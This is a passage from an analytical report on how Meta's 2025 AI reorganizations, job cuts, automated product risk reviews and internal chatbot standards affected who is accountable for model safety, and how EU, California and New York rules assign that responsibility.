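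- TBD Lab (for "to be determined"), a small team under Wang himself, would train Meta's largest models.
- FAIR would continue long-term research under Fergus, with LeCun as its chief scientist.
- Products and Applied Research, under Friedman, would turn models into features for consumers and businesses.
- MSL Infra, under Aparna Ramani, would run the data centers, chips and software tools that the other groups needed.

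The stated purpose was speed. Bloomberg's *Meta Restructures AI Group Again in Pursuit of Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Wang as writing that "Superintelligence is coming," and that to take it seriously Meta had to organize around research, products and infrastructure. Safety was not one of the three areas, so the person in charge of it, if there was one, was not among the group heads. This does not necessarily mean that Meta neglected safety, since a company can put safety staff inside each group, and some people think they do better work there than in a separate department.

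Wang dissolved AGI Foundations twelve weeks after Cox created it. *Meta Is Shaking Up Its AI Division Again. Now What?* (Glover, 2025) reported that the group's members would go to products, infrastructure and FAIR, and that the memo did not mention TBD Lab as a destination. Frenkel joined the infrastructure group. The team that trained Meta's next large model would therefore consist mainly of people who had not trained the last one. They had plenty of experience from other companies, but did not necessarily know Meta's framework, its reference classes or the judgments its testers had made about Llama.

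Wang wrote in the memo that Products and Applied Research would take in teams from several "pillars" of the old organization, including "Trust", according to Field (2025), in *What's really happening with the hires at Meta Superintelligence Labs*. This may bear directly on safety. At technology companies, "trust" usually covers work on abuse, harmful content and privacy, and it is unclear whether Meta's pillar also included tests for catastrophic risks. Wang wanted to bring "product-focused research efforts closer to product development". Being close helps a safety team learn about a feature while there is still time to change it. It also puts the team under an executive whose main job is to ship the feature, the arrangement Haddon-Cave warned against after the Nimrod inquiry.

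FAIR's position changed the most. For most of its history it had chosen its own research problems and published the results. Wang now wanted it to be "an innovation engine for MSL", with its ideas going into TBD Lab's large training runs. This might have made FAIR more useful, since LeCun complained that product teams had ignored its best ideas. But a laboratory that supplies the methods for a model is less able to give a second opinion on whether the model is safe. There is no public sign that FAIR had been giving such opinions, and it had already reported to the same executive as the Llama group before Wang arrived, so Meta lost a potential safeguard more than an existing one.

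Nearly everyone now reported to Wang, including Friedman, whom Zuckerberg had introduced in June as Wang's partner. Press accounts differed on whether Zhao, the chief scientist, did too. Glover wrote that Zhao was the only leader whom the memo did not describe as reporting to Wang, whereas Goldman (2025), in *Meta wants to speed its race to ‘superintelligence’*, counted Zhao among the group heads who did. If Glover is right, Zhao might have had the independence to object to a release that Wang wanted, but nobody has reported that this was the intention.

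Wang also took control of hiring. A second memo, which Field saw, paused recruitment across MSL except for "business critical roles", which Wang's staff would consider case by case every week. A testing team that lost its biologist in August, for example, would have had to persuade Wang's staff that the vacancy was critical to the business. Meta spokesperson Andy Stone called both the pause and the new structure "mundane", describing them as ordinary planning after a burst of hiring.

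### The third restructuring or the fourth

ETCentric's *Meta Superintelligence Labs Continues to Restructure Groups* described the August change as the third restructuring in three months. The Information, which reported the plan before Wang announced it, called the same change the fourth in six months.

The count of three can be reconstructed from Cox's split on May 27, the creation of MSL on June 30 and Wang's four groups on August 19. A count of four requires another change since February. Which change was counted is unconfirmed, but it could be the change of leadership at FAIR, or Wang's arrival in mid-June if The Information counted that separately from the creation of MSL. Other outlets repeated the figure of four, and Capital Brief's *Meta splits AI division into four new groups in latest restructuring* used the heading "Fourth reboot".

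How long people stayed in particular posts is more informative about responsibility than either number, since a reorganization can leave a dozen duties without an owner or change none of them. Hayes took over AI products in late May, but Meta moved him to run Threads, its rival to X, before the August memo. Friedman then ran the products group. In late October Meta brought in Vishal Shah, who had led its metaverse work for four years, to run AI products under Friedman, as Bloomberg's *Meta Shifts Metaverse Executive to AI Following Job Cuts* (2025) reported. So if the framework's "relevant product team" had to review a model's residual risk, the executive in charge of that team changed two or three times in five months.

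### The October cuts

Wang announced on October 22 that MSL would cut roughly 600 of its several thousand positions. The cuts affected FAIR, the product teams and infrastructure, but not TBD Lab. If MSL had three to five thousand positions, it cut about 12% to 20% of them, and a somewhat higher share in the three affected groups.

He blamed bureaucracy, writing in a memo obtained by Axios (*Meta slashes jobs in its AI operations*, 2025) that a smaller team would need "fewer conversations" to reach a decision and that each person would be "more load-bearing". Meta expected most of those affected to find other jobs inside the company, so far fewer than 600 may have left Meta.

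Meta probably protected TBD Lab for several reasons. The lab had many of the expensive researchers Zuckerberg had recruited over the summer, and TechRepublic's *Meta Cuts 600 Jobs in AI Division to Streamline Operations*, drawing on CNBC, linked the decision to his wish to keep them. The older groups had also grown large, and FAIR and the product teams had often competed for computing power. TBD Lab was only a few months old, so it was unlikely to have built up the layers of management that Wang was complaining about. Zuckerberg had also decided months earlier that Meta's existing AI teams were not producing the breakthroughs he wanted, and TBD Lab was his response. The lab kept hiring through the cuts. Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, had turned down Meta's reported offer of $1.5 billion in the summer but had joined by October.

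The cuts came two months after Wang had told FAIR to supply ideas to TBD Lab. FAIR now had to do that with fewer people, while TBD Lab kept growing. Wang may have thought that FAIR was too big for its new job, but its researchers had less time for any other work, which would include checking other teams' models.

Wang's remark about conversations was partly right, because many of the people consulted on a decision in a large company add little but delay. But the framework depends on conversations in which people from different departments contribute to the risk assessment. Cutting meetings about who could use which chips would not have harmed safety, but cutting the meeting where a biologist could say that a test looked wrong would have. The organization chart would look the same in either case. A "load-bearing" person with more scope has clearer responsibility, but is also harder to replace.

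### Whether safety or evaluation staff lost their jobs

Nobody outside Meta appears to know whether the October cuts affected staff who tested models for dangerous abilities. Axios and the other outlets broke the cuts down by group, not by function, and Meta gave the same three groups when it confirmed them. None of the coverage identifies a team that did this testing, whether cut or kept.

The August structure allows a rough guess about who was exposed. The former "Trust" staff had moved into Products and Applied Research, which lost jobs. Any researchers at FAIR who studied evaluation or the robustness of models were in a group that lost jobs too. Staff who tested models from inside TBD Lab, if there were any, were safe. So the cuts could have missed the people who carried out the framework entirely, or they could have fallen on them heavily. (Meta also cut jobs that month in its risk organization,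 which handles product reviews and is separate from MSL.)

Version 1.1 names no testing team, so it can't be used to work out whether the October cuts affected the people who do the testing. Had Meta named the team's head and given its approximate size in February, one question in October would have settled this. Even without those details, Meta could have volunteered a one-sentence statement that the cuts did not affect frontier risk testing, but there is no record that it did.

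### LeCun leaves

The Financial Times reported in November that LeCun planned to leave and start his own company. He confirmed this to colleagues in a November 19 memo, which Bloomberg obtained, and said he would leave at the end of the year (*Meta AI Pioneer LeCun Announces Exit, Plans New Startup*, 2025). He had been at Meta since 2013, when he founded FAIR. Meta planned to partner with the new company.

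LeCun's main stated reason was scientific. He thinks large language models are a "dead end" on the way to superintelligence, and he wanted to build world models, which learn how physical things behave from video and spatial data and use this to plan. Meta had committed to large language models, and LeCun described its new recruits as "completely LLM-pilled". Smith (2025) reported in December that LeCun's company, Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, was in talks to raise money at a valuation of about $3.5 billion.

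LeCun also objected to how Meta now ran research. SiliconANGLE's *Yann LeCun’s exit highlights tensions in Meta’s shifting AI strategy* (2025) noted that the restructuring had moved him from Cox's supervision to Wang's. "You don't tell a researcher what to do," he told the Financial Times. He called Wang "young" and "inexperienced" and said he had no background in research, but granted that Wang learned fast and knew what he didn't know. He said staying had become "politically difficult". He had not complained publicly about conditions at Meta when he announced his departure, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta Chief AI Scientist Yann Lecun exits company* (2025).

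LeCun did not cite safety, the framework or a disputed release among his reasons for leaving. He said he had played almost no part in Llama since its first version, so he is unlikely to have been running its tests. His departure probably hurt FAIR's influence more than Meta's safety procedures. He was famous enough to contradict the Chief AI Officer in public and keep his job, at least for a while, which few of the remaining researchers could have counted on.

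### The sequence in one table

The last column covers what Meta or its executives wrote when announcing each change. There, "none known" means that press accounts of the announcement, including the passages they quote, contain no mention.

| Date (2025) | Change | Head of model training | Head of research | Mention of the framework or safety duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 1 | Pineau announces that she will leave FAIR | Al-Dahle (generative AI group) | Pineau, until May 30 | None known; Pineau hoped Meta would deploy AI "responsibly" |
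| May 27 | Cox splits the generative AI group into products and AGI Foundations | Al-Dahle and Frenkel | Pineau, for three more days | None known |
| June 30 | Zuckerberg creates MSL | Wang, over the whole division | Zuckerberg named no head of FAIR | None |
| Late July | Zuckerberg names a chief scientist for MSL | Wang, with Zhao as chief scientist | LeCun, according to VentureBeat | None known |
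| August 19 | Wang divides MSL into four groups and dissolves AGI Foundations | Wang (TBD Lab) | Fergus, with LeCun as chief scientist | None known; the "Trust" teams moved to products |
| October 22 | Wang cuts about 600 jobs | Wang | Fergus and LeCun | None known |
| November 19 | LeCun announces that he will leave | Wang | Fergus, with LeCun until the end of the year | None known |

### Clearer responsibility or lost duties

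Meta defended the reorganizations by arguing that small teams with one leader decide faster and know what they are responsible for. Cox made this argument in May, when he promised more ownership, and Wang repeated it in August and October. Wang conceded that reorganizations "can be disruptive" but thought that getting the structure right would bring "more velocity over the long term". Some outsiders agreed, including Mike Proulx of the research firm Forrester, who told Goldman that he wasn't worried by the upheaval because frequent changes of direction come "with the territory" in a fast-moving field.

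The evidence on speed mildly favors Meta. The reorganized division released Muse Spark in April 2026, about ten months after Wang's arrival. The model beat rivals on a difficult health benchmark, although Meta acknowledged that it was behind on coding and long unsupervised tasks (Fortune, 2026). Ars Technica's *Inside Meta's attempts to play catch-up with AI* (2026) called it Meta's most credible AI model yet. Nobody knows whether the old teams would have done as well with the same money.

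The claim about responsibility is harder to accept. Meta ended the year with one person over all its AI work, but it had begun the year that way too, since FAIR and the Llama group both reported to Cox. Unlike Cox, who had been a step removed from training, Wang also ran the laboratory that trained the largest models. Meta didn't say who had the final say on releases. If Wang did, the same person was building the model and judging whether it was safe. His official Meta biography, *Alexandr Wang*, credits him with shaping the company's AI vision and driving its initiatives "from concept to execution", but doesn't mention a duty to stop one.

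Critics made two complaints, and the evidence for them is uneven. The first is that repeated change drives out people who know the work. Meta had lost important Llama researchers before MSL existed, then Pineau, then LeCun, who predicted that many more would leave. Daniel Newman, head of the research firm Futurum, expected the new team to need "a period of acclimation". Cat Valverde, founder of an AI consulting firm, told Glover that adding new hires after four restructurings in six months "just compounds the mess", though she saw the hiring pause as a sensible response. But some reports of an exodus were exaggerated. Field found that only one active member of TBD Lab had quit by the end of August, and that two others the press had counted as departures had never started there.

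The second complaint, that a safety duty was lost in the reorganizations, is an inference. The analysts worried about whether Meta could compete, and LeCun about how it treated researchers. None of them identified a skipped test or a missing sign-off. The inference is still reasonable. Between April and October, Meta dissolved the team responsible for Llama, moved the "Trust" staff, replaced the head of research, took FAIR out of the product chief's organization and cut jobs in three of four groups, all while its framework described the people who applied it as "a leadership team". An organization can make such changes and keep every duty covered if someone lists the duties beforehand and checks each one afterward. Meta may have had such a list, but it did not mention one in the memos. Mentioning it would have been easy and would have reassured the staff who had to carry out the work.

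Meta and the critics could also both be right. Wang could have made it much clearer who trains a model, who builds products from it and who pays for the chips, without clarifying who can refuse to release it. The first three affect daily work, so employees quickly notice if nobody is in charge of them. If nobody is in charge of refusing a release, employees might not notice for months, until a model is ready and its test results are bad.

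## May to October 2025: automated product risk reviews

While Meta was reorganizing its AI teams, it was also changing how it approved ordinary products. Its product risk reviews check new features before launch for problems with privacy, safety and integrity, a category that includes violent content and falsehoods. These reviews are separate from the Frontier AI Framework. Outsiders know more about who can stop a launch under the reviews than under the framework, because a federal order governs part of the review process and reporters obtained internal documents about it.

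In *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy*, published by NPR on May 31, Allyn and Bond (2025) reported that Meta would soon automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. They based their report on internal documents, including a slide describing the new process, and on interviews with current and former employees, most of whom spoke anonymously.

### The review before and after

Under the old system, people did almost all of the reviewing. Risk assessors considered whether a change to Instagram, WhatsApp or Facebook might violate users' privacy, harm minors or spread misleading content. The product team couldn't release an update to billions of users until the assessors approved it. Meta's *Upholding Our Commitment to Protecting Your Privacy* (2023) gives an average of 1,200 products and features reviewed a month.

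Under the new system, most projects go through these steps:

1. The product team fills out a questionnaire about its project.
2. An AI-driven system returns an "instant decision", which identifies the areas of risk and the requirements the project has to meet.
3. The team makes any changes it needs and verifies that it has met the requirements.
4. The team launches the product.

People still review some projects, including those that involve new risks or whose teams want more feedback. But manual review is no longer the default, and Allyn and Bond wrote that product teams now decide whether to have one. EMARKETER's *Meta to automate risk assessments and project launch decisions, reducing human oversight* cited a February report by The Information that privacy teams might lose their authority to delay launches.

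Suppose a team wants to let Instagram users share their location with friends. The team reports that the feature uses location data, and the system requires it to ask for consent and delete the data after a fixed time. The team does both and launches. A human assessor might have asked what happens if one of those friends is an abusive former partner. The system can flag that problem only if someone has already written it into the requirements or the AI infers it from the team's description.

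Meta disputed that software was making the decisions. Rob Sherman, its deputy chief privacy officer, wrote on LinkedIn in June that the tool flags the legal and policy requirements for a product and does not decide questions of risk, according to CPO Magazine's *Meta Announces New Layoff of Privacy Compliance Employees*. This is hard to reconcile with the slide's "instant decision", but the difference may be partly one of wording. If the system lists the requirements and the team confirms that it has met them, the product goes out without formal approval from either the software or an independent reviewer.

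### "Low-risk decisions"

Meta told NPR that it was automating only "low-risk decisions" and still using human expertise for "novel and complex issues". This is consistent with the 90% figure, because most changes to a large app are small, and at the 2023 volume the remaining 10% would still give reviewers about 120 projects a month.

The kinds of change described in the documents are harder to reconcile with Meta's reply. Allyn and Bond found that the system would handle most approvals of critical updates to Meta's algorithms, new safety features and changes to how people may share content. Meta was also considering automating reviews of youth risk, integrity and AI safety. Perhaps it meant to automate only the minor cases in each area, but someone would still have to decide which cases were minor.

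Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, doubted that product teams could do this well. Most product managers and engineers "are not privacy experts", he told NPR, and Meta judges them partly on how fast they launch. He had seen self-assessments turn into "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks". His objection is more about who fills out the form than about the AI. A team that wants to launch quickly has a reason to describe its project as routine, and the system relies on that description.

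A former executive who spoke anonymously expected "less rigorous scrutiny and opposition" and therefore more harm. Another former employee thought the change was almost "self-defeating" for Meta, since outside scrutiny of its launches regularly finds problems the company should have taken more seriously. An employee close to the reviews called the change "fairly irresponsible". None of them pointed to a harmful product the new system had let through, but the rollout had only been accelerating since April.

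Michel Protti, Meta's chief privacy officer for product, had told staff in March that the company was "empowering product teams" and wanted to simplify decisions. Katie Harbath, who spent a decade in public policy at Facebook, partly agreed. She thought automation could cut duplicated work, and that a company wanting both speed and quality would need more AI, with people checking it. Meta said it was auditing the system's decisions on projects that no person had assessed. Such audits can catch a team that played down its project if auditors compare the questionnaire with the finished product, but not if they check only whether the decision fits the answers.

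The changes may have affected Europe less. According to an internal announcement, Meta's headquarters in Ireland would keep decision-making and oversight for products and user data in the European Union, where the law requires more of large platforms.

### The Federal Trade Commission order

Meta must keep the privacy part of these reviews. In 2012 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, ordered the company, then called Facebook, to stop misleading users about privacy. In July 2019 the FTC accused Facebook of breaking that order, and Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion and accept a stricter 20-year order. The FTC (2019) said the new order removed Zuckerberg's "unfettered control" over privacy decisions.

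The FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020) requires a privacy review before Meta introduces any "new or modified product, service, or practice" that collects, uses or shares personal information. In the review, Meta must assess the risks, the safeguards, and whether users get enough notice and, where necessary, give consent. It must record the result, such as approval, approval with conditions or rejection. When the risk is material, for example because a product is aimed at minors or uses health data, Meta must also write a fuller report that lists the known safeguards it chose not to use, with a reason for each.

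The order's rules for the privacy program do not require a person to carry out the review, so automating it is not in itself a violation, as long as the system really assesses the risks and Meta keeps the records. Every two years, an independent assessor examines how well the program works, and the findings go to the FTC. The assessor may not rely mainly on statements from management.

The order is also much clearer about responsibility than the Frontier AI Framework was in 2025:

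| Job | Privacy reviews under the FTC order | Frontier AI Framework, version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the rules | The order sets minimum requirements; designated compliance officers, including the chief privacy officer for product, run the program | No named owner |
| Running the tests | Meta, by people or software | Shared among departments |
| Approving the release | No named approver, but Meta must record each decision | "A leadership team" |
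| Checking the approver | A board privacy committee, an independent assessor and the FTC | Nobody |

Zuckerberg cannot remove the chief privacy officer for product from the compliance role unless a majority of the board's privacy committee agrees. He and the compliance officers must certify to the FTC every quarter that the privacy program complies with the order, and a false certification can bring civil and criminal penalties. The order also includes a mild version of management of change, requiring Meta to adjust its privacy program in light of material changes to its operations. Unlike the British nuclear and defense rules, it doesn't require Meta to do this before making the change.

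Protti held the protected post and was the executive who promoted the automation, so his job security didn't lead him to defend manual review. He may have thought automated reviews were better, and the order gives him the independence to act on that view too.

In May 2023 the FTC alleged that Meta had not fully complied with the order. The independent assessor had found several gaps and weaknesses in Meta's privacy program. The FTC proposed to bar Meta from launching new or modified products until the assessor confirmed in writing that no important ones remained, which would have given an outsider close to a veto over launches. Meta replied that it had met all the order's requirements after the first assessment and had kept investing since.

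Meta and the FTC were still fighting over the proposal when Meta automated its reviews, and the dispute continued into 2026. An appeals court revived Meta's dismissed challenge to the FTC proceeding, and by April Meta had filed a new motion to stop the agency, according to MLex's *US asks court to reject Meta's renewed attempt to stop reopening* (2026). Yuan and Swift (2026) noted in *US FTC fights Meta's fresh attempt to stop reopening* that the case could end with a ban on using minors' data to target advertisements or train AI. A lawyer for Meta has argued that only the federal court in Washington, not the FTC, has jurisdiction over the settlement, according to Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*.

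### The October cuts in the risk organization

In October 2025, around the time of the cuts in Meta Superintelligence Labs, Protti told the risk organization in a memo obtained by Business Insider that it would lose jobs too. In *Meta says it's replacing jobs with tech in new round of layoffs*, Molla quotes him as explaining that Meta had moved from "bespoke, manual reviews" to a more consistent and automated process, and that "we don't need as many roles in some areas as we once did". He said the new process gave more accurate and reliable results.

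Protti gave no figure for the cuts. The Week's *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (2025) takes its number from the New York Times, whose sources said that most of those affected reviewed projects for privacy and integrity risks. CPO Magazine, describing the same reporting, said that at least 100 people would leave or move to other jobs. Without the size of the risk organization, the number doesn't show what share of its reviewers Meta lost.

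The memo did identify some of the teams. CPO Magazine listed the product risk program managers, a shared services team, and Global Security and Privacy. Meta planned to merge the last of these with the data protection officer's team and a group called Readiness, under the name Regulatory Compliance Programs, and to consolidate some jobs in London. (The magazine dated the memo October 29, but The Week had already quoted it on October 24.)

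This was more information than Meta gave about the cuts in its AI division, where nobody outside the company knows whether testers lost their jobs. According to Protti, automation replaced the product reviewers Meta cut, but the published parts of the memo contain no error rates. To test his claim that automation is more accurate, Meta could give the same sample of projects to the system and to experienced reviewers, then count the serious risks each missed. Meta hasn't said publicly whether it has done this.

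Remaining reviewers who handle only the hardest 10% of cases may do that work better because they no longer fill out forms. But they also see fewer ordinary projects, which may make it harder for them to notice when the system has wrongly classified a project as ordinary.

### The system in 2026

By March 2026 Meta had widened its privacy reviews into a company-wide program called Risk Review, with AI "at its core". *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* (Protti, 2026) describes a system that fills in documents, finds the legal requirements that apply to a product, and scans proposals and code for problems while engineers are still writing. In most cases AI does the first pass. Protti wrote that manual processes should be "the fallback — not the default". Experts check for accuracy and concentrate on new or high-impact cases.

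Scanning the code may answer part of Krieger's objection, since the system no longer relies entirely on what the product team reports. Protti wrote that Meta carries out tens of thousands of reviews a year, but his description doesn't make clear whether experts check every result or only a sample. He also wrote that the program produced "dramatically better outcomes" but offered no measurements.

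Two Meta engineers, Cohn-Gordon and Fonarov (2026), gave a more concrete defense in *Privacy Review for Non-Maniacs*. They compared the old procedure to asking programmers for screenshots to prove that their code had passed its tests, when a computer could just run the tests. If Meta requires that users be able to delete their data, a script can check whether the data is deletable. About half of Meta's roughly 500 privacy requirements now depend on such automated checks.

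For requirements like that one, the engineers are probably right. A script checks every product the same way, while a screenshot shows a reviewer only that the feature worked once. But the script works because someone has already decided exactly what the product must do. It can't check whether a new feature will make teenagers unhappy, or whether the list of 500 requirements has a gap. EPIC, a US privacy advocacy group, similarly argued that an assessor needs expertise from several disciplines and an understanding of who will use a product and whom it will affect.

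### Human approval of the chatbot standards

People can also approve bad rules. In August 2025, Reuters reported on *GenAI: Content Risk Standards*, an internal document of more than 200 pages that told Meta's staff and contractors what its chatbots were allowed to say. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved the document, according to Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*.

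The document allowed a chatbot to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. It also allowed a chatbot to write a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people, and to write a false medical story about a living member of the British royal family if it added a disclaimer. According to the document, permitted answers were not necessarily ideal, but that is a poor defense of the passage on children.

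The rules covered these cases. The passage on children came with examples and a limit on how a chatbot could describe children under 13, so somebody had considered what to allow and had allowed too much. It is unknown whether every approver read that page. Approval by many people can mean less than approval by one, because each may rely on the others to check. In a document of more than 200 pages, a lawyer might check the legal parts and assume that the ethicist had checked the rest, while the ethicist made the same assumption about the lawyer.

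Meta removed the passages on flirting and romantic role-play with children after Reuters asked about them. Its spokesperson Andy Stone called them "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and admitted that Meta had enforced those policies inconsistently. Meta did not change other passages that Reuters had raised, and it declined to share the new version. It later blocked its chatbots from discussing self-harm or romance with teenagers, as The Decoder (2025) reported.

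Naming the approvers therefore did not produce a sound decision, but it did make the failure easier to investigate, because Reuters could report which departments had signed off and one of the approvers held an identifiable post. A question from outside the company led Meta to correct the rules. An independent check before approval might have led to the same correction earlier.

An automated reviewer that compared a new chatbot with these standards would have passed it and every similar one after it. A human reviewer might also have followed the standards, but might have been shocked enough to object, so the case doesn't show that people are worse than software at this work. Automation therefore makes the people who write the rules more important, and Protti described writing the rules as the job humans would keep.

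### Whether automation reached the framework

Nothing public shows that an automated system has rated a Meta model under the Frontier AI Framework or approved one for release. The reviews NPR described cover apps and features, and Protti's 2026 post covers products, features and services.

The closest evidence is that "AI safety" was among the areas Meta was considering automating. In a product review, the phrase more likely refers to how a chatbot treats its users than to whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, though NPR's report doesn't settle the question. CPO Magazine wrote that the October cuts affected staff responsible for AI safety, but none of the teams it listed has an obvious connection to testing models. Version 2 of the framework mentions mandatory launch reviews, but Meta published it in April 2026, so it is weak evidence about the 2025 decisions.

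The two systems could still affect each other. Version 1.1 includes compliance and privacy staff among the people who may contribute to a model's risk assessment, and those are the kinds of staff Protti was cutting. A feature can also change what a model can do. If a product team gave Meta's assistant a tool for running code on other computers, Meta might need to repeat the framework's cyber tests. The product review would be an obvious place to notice this, but only if someone had put a question about it on the review form.

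Mistakes in product features are also easier to reverse than mistakes in open-weight releases. Meta can switch off a bad feature, as it did with the chatbots' romantic role-play, so it can tolerate some errors in exchange for speed. It can't switch off weights it has published, so a 90% automated process is much harder to justify for an open-weight release than for a new button on Instagram.

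## July 2025 to 2026: laws that ask who is responsible

Meta's framework was voluntary when published, as were the Seoul commitments behind it. The FTC's order was binding but covered only privacy. Lawmakers then began to turn frontier safety frameworks into legal duties. The European Union's rules for advanced models took effect on August 2, 2025, and California's SB 53 followed on January 1, 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

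Meta made all its 2025 changes before any regulator could enforce these laws. Wang divided MSL into four groups 17 days after the EU duties began, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, could not enforce those duties for another year. California's law took effect ten weeks after the October job cuts.

### The EU's AI Act and Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on providers of models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Under Article 55, the provider must test the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft and attack. The article does not require the provider to appoint a safety officer or committee.

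The Commission published more detailed guidance on July 10, 2025, in a voluntary Code of Practice written by independent experts. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, considered its safety chapter the clearest account so far of what the EU expects from frontier developers. In the chapter's eighth commitment, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, ask signatories to define who is responsible for systemic risk at every level of the company. They divide the work into four roles. A company may arrange these to suit its own structure, but it can generally count on having met the requirement if it follows this pattern:

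| Role | What it involves | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervising how the company manages risk | A board committee or another independent body |
| Ownership | Managing the models' risks and the response to serious incidents | Executives who run research or products |
| Support and monitoring | Helping with risk assessments and watching how well the process works | An executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not run research or products |
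| Assurance | Telling the board or independent body whether the process is adequate | Internal audit, with outside help where appropriate |

This is close to what Haddon-Cave wanted after the Nimrod inquiry. An executive with a launch date may own the risk, but a different executive who has no launch date has to monitor it. Under Meta's August 2025 structure, Wang could have owned the risk but could not have monitored it, because he also ran TBD Lab.

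Signatories also promise to give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power, and to encourage employees to raise concerns. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) turns the commitment into a template, with separate headings for responsibilities, resources and risk culture. Each signatory must describe in its framework how it has allocated responsibility. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, receives the full text, but the public may get only a summary.

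### Meta's refusal to sign

Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, announced on July 18, 2025, that the company would not sign the EU's AI Code of Practice. "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI," he wrote on LinkedIn, as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Meta Says It Won’t Sign EU’s AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (2025). He objected that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and included measures "far beyond the scope of the AI Act", as Kroet (2025) also reported. He added that it could slow AI development in Europe and hurt European companies, according to The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty*.

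On responsibility, Kaplan had a point about scope, because Article 55 requires a provider to reduce risks and a board committee is only one way to make sure it does. But in a statement published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, the experts who led the drafting called the Code a voluntary tool that offered "a way of complying", so a company that disliked the committee could propose something else. In the passages reporters quoted, Kaplan did not specify which measures he meant, so there is no reason to think that this commitment was the main obstacle.

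OpenAI had already said it would sign, and Google and Anthropic did so within weeks. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, which includes the commitment on responsibility, and left out the chapters on transparency and copyright. Meta could have done the same, but there is no public evidence that it has signed any part since.

Meta must still comply with the Act despite refusing to sign the Code. A provider that doesn't sign must show the Commission that it meets its duties by other adequate means, and the Commission's guidelines suggest that the provider compare its measures with the Code's. The AI Office could ask Meta who does the work that the Code divides among the four roles, and Meta would need a good answer even if it used different titles. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, wrote in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's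 first requests for information* that the office expects companies either to sign the Code or to comply with its three chapters "another way". If so, the Code is becoming the standard even for companies that rejected it, which gives some support to Kaplan's complaint about uncertainty.

### California's SB 53

California's governor signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025. Its strictest duties apply to "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU figure, and that had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, counting affiliates. Meta easily passes the revenue test. The computing test is harder for outsiders to apply because developers often keep private how much computing they use.

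A company that meets both tests must write, publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risk. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025 (Artificial intelligence models* (2025), defines this as a risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The framework has to cover ten subjects, three of which bear on who is responsible:

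- how the company reviews risk assessments and safeguards when it decides whether to release a model or use it extensively in-house;
- how it revisits and updates the framework;
- what "internal governance practices" it uses to make sure people carry the framework out.

SB 53 doesn't require a company to give anyone's title or to have a board committee or independent reviewer, so Meta's phrase "a leadership team" might have been enough. If Meta met the law's computing threshold, SB 53 applied to version 1.1 of its framework for about three months, until the second version came out in April 2026. No court appears to have considered whether version 1.1 complied.

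SB 53 is stricter than version 1.1, in which Meta counted rival models in its baseline for uplift. Under the California definition, a developer may disregard information only if people can already get it in a similar form from a source other than a general AI model, so the developer can't excuse a dangerous model by pointing to a rival's equally dangerous one.

Large developers must review their frameworks every year. If they make a "material modification", they have 30 days to publish the new text and a justification. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a report summarizing the risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators. This requirement applies to open-weight releases, since the law covers making a model available for others to copy or modify. The report doesn't have to identify who approved the release.

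SB 53 also forbids a large developer from making materially false or misleading statements about how it carries out its framework, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. This could help outsiders more than the publication rules do, because a company now takes a legal risk if it publicly describes a safety process it no longer follows.

Employees are most likely to know when work under a developer's safety framework has stopped. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) protects those who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. If they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the law or created a serious catastrophic danger, they may tell the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. The bill also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. A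 researcher who leaves safety work in a reorganization might lose this particular protection at the time they have something to report.

The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, and it applies to a company that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework" (Counsel Stack, *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 22757.15*, 2025). This is a real change, because nobody could fine Meta for breaking its Seoul promises. But $1 million is very little to a company of Meta's size, and the publicity from a lawsuit would probably worry it more.

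### New York's RAISE Act and federal pre-emption

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and, on March 27, 2026, signed amendments that brought it closer to California's law. The two laws now require identical frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Unlike California's law, New York's creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the department's rulemaking power as broad. The department might use that power to settle questions that California left open, such as how much a framework must disclose about governance.

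Federal action could still override both state laws. On December 11, 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stood in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order cannot override a state law by itself; that would take a court ruling or an act of Congress.

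Members of Congress have worked on at least two proposals. In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a House draft that would override state laws for three years. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). By September, Senate negotiators were considering a different draft, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). It would also override state laws, but it would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block an unsafe model. Someone outside Meta could then stop a release, which neither state law provides for.

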